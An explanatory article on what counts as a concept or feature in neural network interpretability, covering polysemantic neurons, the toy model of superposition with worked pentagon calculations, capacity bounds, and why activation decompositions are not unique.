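# What counts as a concept in neural network interpretability, and why superposition leaves the answer open

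## What researchers mean by a concept, a feature and a neuron

Concept-based interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour through units of meaning such as "stripes", "Monday" or "beak". Most other explanation methods mark the pixels or words that contributed most to a prediction. This shows where the decisive evidence was, but not what the network detected there. "This is a parrot because it has a beak" is an explanation through a concept. The same concept applies to many pictures, and a person can dispute the explanation without having seen the network's code.

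Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the field's papers from 2017 to July 2023 and found very different definitions of "concept". In the loosest sense, a concept is a unit of meaning that can recur across inputs. Researchers disagree about what else should be required. This matters in practice because a method that looks for the wrong kind of thing inside a network will still return an answer.

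### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. A layer with 1,000 activations has a 1,000-dimensional activation space, and each input corresponds to one point in that space. A neuron is one coordinate of that point, taken just after the nonlinear function. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) places the neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer, between its two weight matrices, where the list of numbers is typically four times as long as the feed-forward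 part's input.

A direction is an arrow of length one in activation space. Multiplying each activation by the arrow's matching coordinate and adding the products gives a number that measures how far the input lies along the arrow. A neuron is the special case where the arrow runs along one axis.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) typically uses the word "neuron" only where the architecture singles out the axes of a vector space. Word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, have no neurons in this sense. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix $M$, and the weights that read the embeddings by $M^{-1}$, the model produces the same outputs even though the coordinates change. A nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately breaks this symmetry and so singles out the axes.

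Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, looked for concepts in Inception-V3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Their method, ACE, cuts the images of one class into segments of several sizes, feeds each segment to the network, and records its activations in a late layer. ACE then groups segments with similar activations into clusters, removes outliers, and treats each cluster as a candidate concept. To score a candidate, it shifts the activations of the class's images slightly towards those of the cluster and measures the share of images whose class score rises. The tyre and the police logo mattered for police vans, but the asphalt under the van did not. For basketball, the most important cluster contained the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The researchers checked 50 training images of basketball and found a jersey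 in 48.

In a language model, the activations at one position in a text have to hold several pieces of information at once. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives an invented example with two dimensions. If the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], the sentence "dogs jump" gets their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. Each word has its own direction, and both words contribute to both coordinates of the sum. The paper also describes a study in which researchers found a component for the Golden Gate Bridge in a language model and strengthened it, after which the model kept mentioning the bridge. Adding a direction to the activations to change the output is called steering.

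A concept is a meaning, and a feature is the structure in activation space that supposedly represents it. The structure may be a neuron, a direction or something with a more complicated shape. Much of the literature, however, uses "concept" and "feature" interchangeably.

### Three demands on one word

A researcher who reports finding the concept "police logo" in Inception-V3 usually claims that a person can understand the concept, that something in activation space corresponds to it, and that the network uses it to reach its answer. The philosopher Freiesleben (2023) separates these three claims in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. A concept is a human concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. A part of a model represents that concept if the part is active when instances of the concept appear, and if removing or altering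 the part removes or changes the concept's effect on the prediction. On this account, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it makes the network fail at sums it could do before.

One of the three claims can be true while another is false. A network that sorts huskies from wolves may rely on the snow in the background, in which case "wolf's muzzle" is a concept that anyone understands but the network does not use. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that a label can fit a feature well without describing the feature's role in the computation. A network may also rely on something that people have no word for, such as a fine texture that happens to predict the class.

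Methods also differ in whether they start with a concept or with a component of the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes both approaches. It reserves the name "concept-based interpretability" for the first, in which researchers list concepts that the network might use and search for components that match them. They know what their concept means, but they may never find it in the network, or may find it and never learn whether the network uses it. In the second approach, reverse engineering, researchers first split the network into components and then try to determine what each one does, so they have a component before they know its meaning.

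If each neuron had one meaning, the order would hardly matter. Elhage and colleagues imagine an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires for only one visual property, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. To learn what the snout neuron means, a researcher looks at the images that activate it and sees that they all show snouts. The neuron is the carrier, so the researcher doesn't have to search activation space for it.

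*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites an image network that learned to detect windows, wheels and car bodies on the way to detecting cars, although it was trained only to produce the final classification. If each neuron had one meaning, the weights would show how the network combines these parts. The input to the car neuron would be a weighted sum of the activations of the window, wheel and body neurons. Setting the wheel neuron to zero would remove its term from the sum and leave the others unchanged.

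Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the equivalent for text, a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and moves the model's output towards or away from blue things when a researcher turns it up or down. If a network consisted entirely of such neurons, each layer would hold one concept per neuron, so researchers could easily count its concepts, which is difficult in other networks.

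Trained networks do not generally look like this. Elhage and colleagues found some neurons that match a single property cleanly, but judged them rare in large language models. One project surveyed by Feldhus and Kopf used GPT-4 to write a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. It then scored each description by how well a model could predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. Only about 1,000 neurons, or one in 300, scored 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. A low score may also reflect a poor description or a weak predicting model, so the figure does not measure the share of neurons without a single meaning. Freiesleben reviewed the evidence on single units, mostly from image networks, and called it very weak because units often responded only loosely to the concept assigned to them and did not play that concept's role in the prediction.

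A polysemantic neuron responds to two or more concepts judged to be distinct. A leading explanation for them is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent those features overlap.

Philosophers also disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main views, which are that concepts are mental representations, abilities (such as telling cats from other things) or abstract meanings. Philosophers generally don't see this as a dispute about wording, because each view comes with its own account of how to study mind and language.

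### Published definitions

Ghorbani and colleagues concede that a precise definition of a concept "is not easy" and instead require a concept to be meaningful, coherent and important. A concept is meaningful if an example of it makes sense on its own and different people attach similar meanings to it. It is coherent if its examples look alike and differ from examples of other concepts. It is important if the network cannot predict the class correctly without it.

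They tested all of these. Thirty people correctly picked the odd one out among six images 99% of the time for ACE's clusters, against 97% for hand-labelled concepts. Participants who chose between segments from one cluster and random segments from the same class found the cluster more meaningful in 95.6% of cases. When the researchers removed the five most important concepts from images that the network had classified correctly, it misclassified more than 80% of them. They also pasted the top four concepts of a class at random onto a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, including zebras, the network still classified more than 80% of these collages correctly.

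Participants agreed less on what the clusters mean. On average, 56% of them described a cluster with the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Both groups saw that the segments belonged together, but they would have listed different concepts. A concept's importance depends on the class, so asphalt fails the importance condition for police vans but could meet it for another class.

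Poeta and colleagues sort the field's uses of "concept" into four kinds, with a bird classifier as their example. A symbolic concept is an attribute that people define in advance, such as "beak". An unsupervised concept basis is a cluster of similar samples that the network has learned, such as green birds, and it need not match any idea people already have. A prototype is a training example or part of one, such as the hooked beak in a photograph of a parrot. A textual concept is a fragment of a written description of the class, such as "a bird with bright feathers". These are different sorts of object, and the same bird classifier could have a different number of concepts under each definition.

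Elhage and colleagues tried to define "feature", by which they mean a property of the input rather than its carrier in activation space. They considered three candidates:

- *Any function of the input.* This is too wide. "Cat" and "car" look like features, whereas "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two, and all of them are functions.
- *Any property that people can understand.* This is too narrow. A network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described.
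- *Any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.* Curve detectors qualify, because they turn up in one capable vision model after another.

They used the last of these definitions, though they called it "slightly circular" and warned against settling on a definition too early. Its main weakness, which they acknowledge in a footnote, is that it helps with properties that already have a neuron in some network, but not with the much more common case of features that researchers only suspect or observe in superposition.

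Later authors have faced the same difficulties. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formally defines a concept as a mapping from inputs to fixed classes. For the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, one such concept maps each board to the number of targets still empty. This mapping is exact, but so is any arbitrary sorting of boards into classes. Only the added requirement that the classes be interpretable excludes the arbitrary ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) takes features to be the units of representation that cannot be disentangled into simpler factors, and calls the notion "central yet elusive".

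*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call "features": single neurons, directions, components of circuits (the subnetworks behind a behaviour), and elements of the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active parts. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers often call its dictionary elements "latents" to avoid confusion.

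Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that is identifiable across contexts, and they drop the requirement that people can name it. For example, "financial institution" is the same concept wherever it occurs, even though the meaning of the word "bank" may depend on its sentence. Under this definition, people understand some concepts and not others. Evidence from the chess program AlphaZero supports the change. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from the program that appear to go beyond existing human chess knowledge.

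Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the concept and causally affects it. They are not wholly consistent, because this definition doesn't require the concept to be understandable to people, but the discussion leading up to it ties features to "human-interpretable" concepts. Other recent work deliberately includes human understanding in the definition. Feldhus and Kopf define a concept as a human-understandable description of a pattern the model has learned, and *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) counts something as a feature only if a person can understand it.

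| Definition | Must people understand it? | Must something in a network correspond to it? | Must the network use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept, Ghorbani and colleagues | Yes | Not stated; its examples must look alike | Yes, to predict a class |
| Symbolic concept, Poeta and colleagues | Yes, people define it | No | No |
| Unsupervised concept basis, Poeta and colleagues | No | Yes, a learned cluster | No |
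| Feature (working definition), Elhage and colleagues | No | Yes, a neuron in a large enough network | Not stated |
| Represented human concept, Freiesleben | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Concept, Feldhus and Kopf | Yes | Yes, a learned pattern | Not stated |
| Concept, Barez and colleagues | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Feature, Barez and colleagues | Not in the formal definition | Yes, a geometric structure | Yes |

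### The circularity of counting

No row of the table gives a criterion for when two concepts are distinct, but terms defined using "concept" need one. Barez and colleagues define a neuron as polysemantic if there are two distinct concepts, each with inputs that strongly activate the neuron, and if intervening on those activations changes the behaviour associated with both. An experimenter can measure the activations and carry out the interventions, but the definition includes no measurement that determines whether there are two concepts or one.

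Definitions of superposition have the same gap. Barez and colleagues write it as $m \gg d$, with $m$ features in $d$ dimensions. The architecture fixes $d$, but the researcher has to supply $m$. Elhage and colleagues offer a more precise test. They write the direction of each feature as a column of a matrix $W$ and say the layer is in superposition if $W^TW is not invertible, which happens exactly when the directions are linearly dependent. The test is mathematically sound, but it requires a complete list of features to begin with.

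An example that Elhage and colleagues borrow from neuroscience shows that the same layer, with the same weights, activations and outputs, can be in superposition or not depending on which concepts are counted. Sixteen pictures combine four shapes with four colours, and a hypothetical layer has eight neurons, one for each shape and one for each colour. A red triangle activates two of them. If each shape and each colour counts as a concept, every neuron has one meaning and there is no superposition. If the concepts are instead the sixteen combinations, such as "red triangle" and "blue square", the neuron for red responds to four of them, which makes it polysemantic. The layer is then also in superposition, because sixteen directions in eight dimensions cannot be linearly independent.

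Whether a red triangle is one concept or a combination of two depends on the data and the task, and the definitions specify neither. In these sixteen pictures colour and shape vary independently, which is a good reason to treat red and triangle as the real concepts. If all triangles were red and nothing else was, the pictures would give no reason to count two concepts rather than one. A network trained to spot warning signs might respond to the combination and to neither part alone. In principle, we could count features by counting the neurons that a sufficiently large network dedicates to them, but for features known only from superposition, nobody has that network to examine.

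In practice, researchers use their judgement to count the concepts a neuron responds to. Few would dispute that a neuron responding to plainly unrelated things responds to more than one concept. Judgement is less reliable for closely related meanings such as "person" and "face", on which Ghorbani's participants disagreed. Sharkey and colleagues also find that satisfying formal definitions are hard to find, but they add that even confused concepts can be useful.

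Researchers can also avoid the problem by making assumptions. Those in causal representation learning, a neighbouring field, assume that a set of true factors generated the data and study whether a method can recover them. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data whose features they had specified, so they knew $m$ before training. They list a principled definition of superposition and polysemanticity among their open questions.

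## How superposition stores more concepts than there are dimensions

The idea that a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions came from word embeddings. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces it to two studies from 2016 and 2018. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2018 study, the vector for the word "tie" was a sum of several directions, and the most important of them lay close to words for clothing and words for competition records. These vectors came from trained models, so nobody knew the true list of features. Elhage and colleagues instead built a network small enough to work through by hand and chose the features themselves.

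### The toy model

The input is a list $x$ of $m$ numbers, and each number stands for one feature, such as a floppy ear in a picture. A feature is absent, with value zero, with probability $S$. Otherwise it takes a random value between 0 and 1. $S$ is the sparsity, so at 90% sparsity each feature is active in one input out of ten. The network has to squeeze the list through a layer with only $d$ dimensions, fewer than $m$, and then rebuild it:

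1. It multiplies the list by a matrix $W$ to get the layer's activations, $h = Wx$. Each column $w_i$ of the matrix is an arrow that belongs to one feature, and $h$ is the sum of these arrows, each scaled by its feature's value.
2. To read a feature back, it multiplies $h$ by the same arrow, coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products, and then adds a learned number $b_i$, the bias.
3. It replaces negative results with zero. This function is called ReLU.

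The reconstruction is $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^TWx + b)$. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the weighted squared error $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The weights reflect the fact that some features are more useful for a task than others. For example, detecting floppy ears accurately helps a network sort dog breeds more than detecting most other features does.

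Before the ReLU, the reading of feature $i$ is

$$\|w_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j + b_i .$$

The first term is the signal. The sum in the middle is interference from other active features whose arrows overlap with this one. If all the arrows are at right angles to each other, every product $w_i \cdot w_j$ is zero and there is no interference, but only $d$ arrows can be at right angles in $d$ dimensions.

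Elhage and colleagues compare the benefit of storing another feature with the harm from its interference. In a linear network, the harm always outweighs the benefit once the dimensions are full, so the best such network stores the $d$ most important features and drops the rest. Adding a ReLU changes this. If only one feature is active and its arrow points away from another feature's arrow, the other feature's reading is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, which is the correct value. A slightly negative bias lets the ReLU also remove the readings caused by small positive overlaps.

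With five features of differing importance and two dimensions, the trained network stored more features as they became sparser. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four as two pairs of opposite arrows and dropped only the least important. At 90%, it stored all five, with their arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

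The smallest case, two equally important features and one dimension, shows why sparsity matters. The network can store one feature and always output the average value of the other, or it can give them the opposite arrows $+1$ and $-1$, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. With opposite arrows and no bias, the network recovers either feature exactly when it is active alone. When both are active, they partly cancel, and the squared errors add up to $1/3$ on average. If each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, the expected loss is $p^2/3$ for the opposite arrows and $p/3 - p^2/4$ for dropping a feature. The opposite arrows are better whenever $p$ is below $4/7$, and at $p = 0.1$ their loss is about a ninth as large.

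How much a layer stores also depends on the decoder. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this same case of two features in one dimension. As the features become sparser, a decoder with a ReLU recovers almost all the variance of both, while the best linear decoder recovers no more than half the variance of each. Their definition of superposition therefore requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder of a stated kind can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. This is stricter than testing whether $W^TW$ is invertible, which does not test how well a decoder can recover the features.

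### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon is easy to check by hand. Five arrows of equal length $L$ point 72 degrees apart, and each feature has the same bias $b$. Suppose one feature has the value 1 and the others are zero. Its reading is $L^2 + b$, which should equal 1. The reading of each neighbour is $L^2 \cos 72° + b$, or $0.309\,L^2 + b$, which should equal zero. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $0.691\,L^2 = 1$, so $L^2 = 1.447$ and $b = -0.447$.

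| Feature | Angle to the active arrow | Overlap | After the bias | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The active one | 0° | 1.447 | 1.000 | 1 |
| Its two neighbours | 72° | 0.447 | 0.000 | 0 |
| The two farther away | 144° | −1.171 | −1.618 | 0 |

The network recovers all five numbers from two. The bias exactly cancels the overlap with the neighbours, the ReLU removes the negative readings, and the extra length of the arrows makes up for what the bias subtracts from the active feature.

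The recovery is exact only for a feature that is fully on. A feature at 0.5 is recovered as $1.447 \times 0.5 - 0.447$, or about 0.28, and a feature below 0.309 is recovered as zero. Training on values spread evenly between 0 and 1 therefore leads to a compromise. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) calculated that, for inputs with a single active feature, the compromise is a length of 1.170 (1.370 when squared) and a bias of −0.282. A feature at 0.5 is then recovered as 0.40, but a feature at 1 is recovered as 1.09, slightly too high, and makes each of its neighbours appear active at 0.14. Averaged over all values, these settings halve the squared error, from 0.032 to 0.016.

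Two active features are harder to recover. With the squared length of 1.447 and the bias of −0.447, and the arrows numbered around the circle, features 1 and 3 at full strength each lower the other's reading by 1.171. Both readings fall below zero, so the ReLU sets them to zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.447 from each, and the bias reduces the total to 0.447. The output shows only feature 2, which was never active. No decoder could correct this from the activations alone, because features 1 and 3 together produce exactly the same point as feature 2 alone at 0.618. Superposition therefore makes the decomposition of activations ambiguous, and only the assumption that few features are active at once favours one interpretation over the other.

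The arrangement also depends on how rare each feature is relative to the others. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features rarer, the pentagon stretched at first. Once that feature was about 2.5 times as rare as the others, the best solution changed abruptly to two pairs of opposite arrows, which represented the other four features and left out the rare one.

Larger networks produced similar shapes. The researchers trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured the share of a dimension that each feature takes up:

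$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\|w_i\|^4 + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2} .$$

A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. The scores bunched at a few fractions, such as $2/3$ for features arranged in triangles, $1/2$ for opposite pairs and $2/5$ for pentagons. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) later explained this in *Spectral Superposition* by proving that once features use up all the available dimensions, they divide into groups that occupy separate subspaces, so features interfere only with others in their group. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly a quirk of the toy model.

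### How many features fit

Very few directions can be nearly perpendicular to each other in two dimensions, but the number grows quickly as dimensions are added. The overlap of two random directions, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is a sum of $d$ small products with random signs, which mostly cancel. Its typical size is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions. The chance that its size exceeds some limit $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-d\epsilon^2/2}$. Since $m$ directions form about $m^2/2$ pairs, some set of $m$ directions keeps every pair within the limit as long as $m$ is below $e^{d\epsilon^2/4}$. For a limit of 0.2, this guarantees about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, with every pair between 78 and 102 degrees apart. In 2,000 dimensions it guarantees about 485 million.

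But small overlaps add up when many features are active. If $k$ features are active and each overlap is below $\epsilon/k$, the total interference stays below $\epsilon$. Replacing $\epsilon$ with $\epsilon/k$ in the formula above shows that the number of dimensions must then grow with $k^2 \log m$. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, proved that a linear reader needs $k^2$ dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, if it has to work for every combination of $k$ active features. A non-linear method that searches for the list of feature activities with the smallest total needs only about $k \log(m/k)$. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the linear reader allows far fewer of them to be active at once.

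A layer may represent features linearly, as a sum of arrows, even when no linear probe can read them out accurately. This matters for interpretability because researchers often treat linear representation and linear readout as the same claim. Garg and colleagues also show that the arrow that represents a feature need not be the arrow used to read it. The arrows for "cat" and "happy" may overlap strongly, but a probe for "cat" will still be exact if it is at right angles to the "happy" arrow. The angle between two features' arrows is therefore not enough to show that one feature interferes with reading the other.

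In an August 2026 paper, Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied the toy model's decoder on a simplified task, in which each feature is either on or off and the network only has to recover which ones are on. If features switch on at random and independently, and the arrows are spread out well, the decoder succeeds with high probability for up to about $d/\log m$ active features. If it must succeed for every possible combination, the limit drops to about $\sqrt{d}$. The limits differ because positive and negative overlaps tend to cancel in a random combination, while in the worst combination all the overlaps push in the same direction.

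They illustrate this with 50 features in 25 dimensions, where every pair has an overlap of magnitude exactly $1/7$. Their theorem guarantees recovery of any combination of up to three active features, but not of larger combinations. In the example they plot, however, the decoder recovers all six active features. Neither guarantee probably applies exactly to trained networks, because the features of real text do not activate independently. Related features often appear together, so a combination whose overlaps interfere with recovery can also be common.

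*The Ball and the Box* (2026) finds that with $d$ dimensions and $k$ active features, the maximum number of features that can be recovered is exponential in $d/k$. The constant in the exponent depends on the standard of recovery and the bias. For a readout that must detect whether several features are active together, setting the bias halfway between "on" and "off" cuts the capacity from $m$ features to $m^{1/4}$, so a capacity of a million features would fall to about 32.

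A network must also compute with the features it stores. Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can calculate the absolute values of features in superposition, and they suggested that trained networks may behave like noisy versions of much larger, sparser ones. The theoretical limits are tighter for computation than for storage. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes two constructions for computing simple logical functions in a layer with $d$ dimensions. One, by Hänni and colleagues, handles about $d^{3/2}$ features per step. The other, by Adler and Shavit, comes close to $d^2$ by resetting each feature to on or off after every step. Both numbers are larger than $d$, but they grow as powers of $d$, not exponentially. Shi and colleagues caution that bounds that seem to conflict often assume different decoders, patterns of activity or permitted errors.

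### Interference depends on more than the angle

In the pentagon, features 1 and 3 cause trouble only when they are active together. If that never happens, their overlap costs nothing. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, built this into a measure of interference between two features:

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\, \pi_{ij}\, M_{ij} .$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap of the two directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which both features are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their values on those inputs. Suppose two directions overlap by 0.5 but are active together on one input in 10,000, while two others overlap by only 0.05 but are active together on one input in 100. If $M_{ij}$ is the same for both pairs, the second pair interferes ten times as much, although a measure based only on angles would rank the first pair as interfering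 more.

They applied the measure to sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. In the most constrained type, the overlap between directions increased during training while the measured interference fell from its peak. The autoencoder had separated the directions that were often active together and let the others overlap. In the least constrained type, positive and negative interactions together accounted for roughly 40 to 50% of the size of the reconstruction, a large share for something researchers usually treat as noise. The measure describes the directions an autoencoder has learned, which may not be the language model's features. A positive value of $I_{ij}$ also does not show that an interaction improves the reconstruction.

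Testing whether interference can help requires a case with known features. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, built one from Wikipedia text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding words such as prepositions, and recorded which of them each stretch of text contained as a list of zeros and ones. The toy model then passed this list through a much smaller layer. Unlike the earlier features, these were correlated in the way that real words are.

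The network used correlations between words. "December" and "Christmas" often occur in the same text, and their arrows pointed in similar directions, so "December" raised the reading of "Christmas". When all twelve months were present, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancelled out. The months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months occur together more often than distant ones. No two months were at right angles, yet a linear decoder recovered 98% of their variance.

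"Beatles" is a more extreme case. The word was too rare to get anything close to a dimension of its own. When the researchers activated it alone, the network hardly recovered it, but in real text the network recovered more than half of the word's variance. Context improved the reading in 81% of the test passages that contained the word, and the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed false alarms in similar passages without it. This helps reconstruction but makes interpretation harder, because a high reading for "Beatles" partly reflects the other words in the passage. It is therefore hard to say whether the network has stored the word or a guess based on its surroundings.

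Elhage and colleagues had also tried correlated features, and found that their networks tended to store them at right angles, or side by side when there was no room. Prieto and colleagues show that helpful overlap is most common when the layer is very small or when training penalises large weights. Keeping features apart requires a nearly full-length arrow for each, whereas features that share a few common patterns can be stored with much shorter arrows. Both mechanisms can operate in one network. In a layer with 800 dimensions, 522 of the most frequent words passed the researchers' test for linear recovery, while 4,073 others could be recovered only with the ReLU.

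Ivanov and colleagues draw a related distinction between two reasons for overlap. "Marine biology" and "abstract algebra" may share dimensions only because they rarely occur together, and an interpreter would want to undo that overlap. The days of the week may instead share dimensions because the network's computation depends on their order, so the overlap is part of what the network represents. A method that treats every overlap as noise would discard this second kind too.

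### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. A neuron can also respond to several features for at least three other reasons.

Neurons can respond to more than one feature without superposition, because features may be at right angles to one another but not line up with the neurons. For example, suppose a layer with two neurons has two features with the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both neurons respond to both features, but a rotation separates them. Similarly, a network that multiplies two numbers $x$ and $y$ can use neurons that respond to their sum and neurons that respond to their difference, since $xy = \frac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$. These neurons respond to both $x$ and $y$ when each is tested separately, but the problem has only two dimensions and nothing is in superposition.

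A network may also represent features nonlinearly. For example, a weak activation of a neuron might stand for one concept and a strong activation for another. The two concepts then share a direction and differ in how far along it the activation lies.

Finally, a network may store items as patterns of neuron activity, without a separate feature for each item. Four neurons that are either on or off can distinguish sixteen items, because they have sixteen possible patterns. Each neuron is on for eight of the items, which need not have anything in common. Mathematicians have built networks that memorise data this way, although ordinary training probably does not produce such extreme versions. One could call each pattern a feature, but then the number of features depends on the decision to count patterns, as it did with the coloured shapes.

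If the features are at right angles and only rotated, a researcher can find axes that separate them all. No such axes exist in superposition, because there are more features than dimensions. Methods that assume a small number of underlying factors may therefore work on rotated features but fail on superposition. Researchers disagree about how much of the polysemanticity in trained language models superposition explains, and in 2026 some disputed that it is the main cause.

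Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, at least in the toy setting. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the compressed layer, which gave it neurons in the strict sense, and trained it with ten features and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented a single feature. When they were active 5 to 8% of the time, the layer stored eight features and every neuron represented more than one. At frequencies in between, the layer contained both kinds of neuron.

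### The experimenter's list

In each of these experiments, the researchers chose the features before training began. The toy model's loss has one term for each listed feature, so training rewards the network for storing exactly those features. If the researchers had listed "cat plus car" as an input and made it sparse and important, the network would have learned a direction for it just as successfully, and the result would not have shown whether that mixture is a concept. The Wikipedia experiment has more realistic correlations but the same limit, since Prieto and colleagues chose words as the features and could have chosen topics.

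The capacity theorems also start from a given list of features. They show that a layer has room for a very large number of features, which answers the objection that superposition is impossible, but they do not show that a trained network uses that capacity. In trained networks, as Shi and colleagues point out, researchers have to estimate the features from activations or weights, usually without a known answer to check against.

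Even a fixed list of features does not always determine what the network stores. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues used six features in three pairs. The two features in a pair were always active together, but with different values. When the features were rare, the network used a separate direction for each of the six. As they became more common, it began to use one direction for both features in a pair. That direction represented the sum of their values and lost the difference, so the layer no longer stored the two listed features separately.

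## Why the same activations can be split into concepts in several ways

Researchers who look for concepts in a trained network usually assume that its activations are a weighted sum of concept directions:

$$z = Dc .$$

Here $z$ holds the layer's $d$ activations on one input. The dictionary $D$ has $m$ columns, and each column $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of one concept. The code $c$ lists how strongly each concept is active on that input. $D$ is the same for all inputs, while $c$ changes from one input to the next. A researcher observes $z$ on many inputs and has to work out both $D$ and $c$.

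Some evidence suggests that activations do add up in this way. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, showed an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The activations for the first two added up to roughly those for the third. Photographs of a dog and a cat gave a similar result. Across ten further examples, the match was statistically significant for the activations but not for the raw pixels. These tests support the idea that activations are sums of concepts, but they don't show which concepts are being summed, since "pink ball" could be one concept or two.

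Nothing in the equation itself settles the list. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$Dc = (DM^{-1})(Mc),$$

so the dictionary $DM^{-1}$ with the code $Mc$ fits every activation equally well. Some of these changes are harmless. If we reorder the concepts, or double the length of a direction and halve its weights, we still have the same concepts. But most matrices mix them, so that "dog" and "cat" become, for example, "dog plus cat" and "dog minus cat". A model is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one answer, up to reordering and rescaling.

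### Rotated concepts

The problem arises even without superposition. Suppose a two-dimensional layer has two concepts, with directions at right angles. Their values are independent and follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint probability density is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(c_1^2 + c_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin, so the activations form a round cloud. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The new values are $(c_1 + c_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(c_1 - c_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and they are again independent and Gaussian with variance 1. A researcher who reports these mixtures as the concepts has satisfied every assumption. Collecting more data would not help, because all rotations predict the same cloud.

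In 1994 Comon proved that this ambiguity disappears if at most one of the concepts is Gaussian. Suppose instead that both values are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The cloud is then a square with its sides parallel to the concept directions. On the rotated axes, the first value reaches its maximum of $\sqrt{2}$ only at a corner of the square, where the second value is zero. These two values are uncorrelated but not independent, so a researcher who assumes independent concepts can reject the rotated axes.

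Independent component analysis, a standard statistical method, relies on this result. It needs at least as many dimensions as concepts, so it does not work under superposition. It also needs the concepts to be independent, and many are not, as in the earlier example of "December" and "Christmas". *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) adds that independence is not enough to identify the concepts if the layer may combine them nonlinearly.

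### Several codes for one activation

Superposition adds a further ambiguity, which remains even if we know every direction exactly. In the pentagon, concepts 1 and 3 at full strength gave the same activation as concept 2 alone at 0.618. If the arrows have length one, this is easy to derive. Arrows 1 and 3 lie on either side of arrow 2, so their sideways parts cancel, and each contributes $\cos 72° = 0.309$ along arrow 2:

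$$\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_3 = 0.618\,\mathbf{d}_2 .$$

Every weighted average of the two codes produces the same activation, for example concepts 1 and 3 at 0.5 with concept 2 at 0.309. The five arrows also add up to zero, so raising all five concepts by the same amount does not change the activation.

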